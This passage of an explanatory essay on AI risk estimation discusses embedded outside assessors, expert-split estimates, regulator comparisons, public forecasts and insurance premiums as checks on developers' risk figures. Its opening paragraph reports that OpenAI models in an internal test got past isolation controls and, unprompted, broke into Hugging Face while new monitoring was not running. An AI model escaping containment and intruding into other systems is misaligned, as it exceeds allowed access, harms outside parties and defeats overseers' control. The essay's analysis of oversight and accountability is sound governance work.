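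OpenAI made a serious underestimate in 2026, although not of this kind. During an internal test, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and, without being instructed to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the escaped model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. This may have been an honest mistake, but it also saved OpenAI computing, since the monitoring adds about 20% to the amount required. OpenAI has since made the monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs.

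### Outside assessors

The most direct remedy is to let people outside the company examine the model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their staff work in a secure environment at OpenAI and assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The rules cover disputes and publication, require assessors to disclose conflicts of interest, and include cooling-off periods, which typically stop people from moving straight between an assessor and the company it assesses. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei wants them to have access similar to that of employees.

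Under Anthropic's rules for outside reviews of its Risk Reports, a reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its success must not depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers see parts of the report that the public does not, and can publish their criticism as long as they don't disclose confidential information.

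However, Anthropic only has to commission such a review if its models have crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge the risk. The Trust can also request a review at any time. The reviewers get 30 days to comment, starting around when the board and the Trust receive the report, which the chief executive has already approved. Their criticism may therefore arrive after the decision, though Anthropic hopes to complete reviews earlier in future. A separate annual check covers whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions.

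Assessors also have an incentive to please the companies that choose them, because an assessor that often reports high risks may get less work. A regulator could remove much of this pressure by collecting a fee from every developer and assigning the assessors itself.

Independent assessors can check some inputs to a risk estimate far better than others. Four organisations working inside OpenAI, for example, can test how well its safeguards resist attack, but they can't find out there how many criminals would use the model.

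### Splitting the question

A company or regulator could also divide the estimate among experts who don't see one another's answers. One might estimate how many criminal groups would use the model, another how often their attacks would succeed, and another how much damage each successful attack would do. None of them would know the cap or whether their answer would put the model over it. In the example with five factors, lowering all five by 15% would be much harder if five people in different organisations each had to lower one.

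This works only if the questions fit together, so the expert on each step of an attack has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded, as in SaferAI's models. Whoever writes the questions and combines the answers can still influence the result by choosing what to ask. Experts who work in the field may also guess which answer would help the developer. The method makes it harder to skew answers deliberately, but it doesn't correct a mistake that all the experts share.

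### A second estimate, in public

A regulator could make its own estimate and compare it with the company's. It has access to intelligence on criminals and foreign governments, and it doesn't earn money from the model. But its estimates may be too high, because officials get blamed for disasters they allowed and seldom for useful products they delayed. If the company estimated 0.3 points and the regulator 1.2, finding and studying the factor on which they disagreed would be more useful than averaging the two figures, since the average would not necessarily be closer to the truth than either one.

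Publishing the estimates would let more people look for errors. Outsiders would find it almost impossible to criticise a headline figure of 0.4 points, but they could question an assumption that only 20 gangs would use the model. Some details would help attackers, so full publication isn't always possible. Anthropic shares the unredacted version of each Risk Report with at least 200 employees, discloses where it has redacted the public version, and lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. This gives some protection, because an executive who misled the public would have to do so in front of many colleagues, although those colleagues may own shares in the company, which could discourage them from speaking up.

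Disclosure would also let people compare a company's forecasts with what happened. Nobody can check a forecast of a rare catastrophe within a few years, but a company could publish forecasts of smaller harms from the same risk model. If it expected criminals to use its system in 20 successful ransomware attacks and investigators found 60, a regulator could require a larger safety margin for the company's next AI system. Companies would then have less to gain from a low estimate.

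### What insurers could add

Carpenter (2026) argues in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government should require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. Insurers have experience estimating what a disaster would cost, which is one of the weakest parts of current risk models. The estimates would also come from companies that don't profit from releasing the AI system.

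A regulator would learn more about how likely an attack is from the premium an insurer charges to cover the damage than from an estimate of what the attack would cost. An insurer that deliberately underestimated the risk would risk losing its own money. Suppose an insurer agrees to pay $1 billion if criminals use a model in an attack that does at least that much damage, and charges the developer $6 million a year. If $2 million of this covers expenses and profit, the insurer expects to pay out an average of $4 million a year, which implies a yearly probability of 0.4%. The model would be just within a cap of 0.5 percentage points.

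Gabriel Weil makes a similar argument in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. He sees a conflict of interest when developers pick their own safety auditors, and would instead require developers to buy liability insurance.

The premium is informative only if the insurer could pay the full claim. Suppose the true probability is 2%, but the insurer has only $200 million and would go bankrupt after a large attack. Its own expected loss is 2% of $200 million, or $4 million a year. It could charge the same $6 million, and a regulator would infer from the premium that the risk was 0.4%, a fifth of its true level. Regulators would need to make insurers hold enough capital to cover the whole loss. No private insurer could do that for the largest disasters, and if the government promised to cover the rest, insurers would again have less reason to price the risk correctly. Nobody would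 be left to make a claim after human extinction, so regulators could not infer the probability of extinction from a premium.
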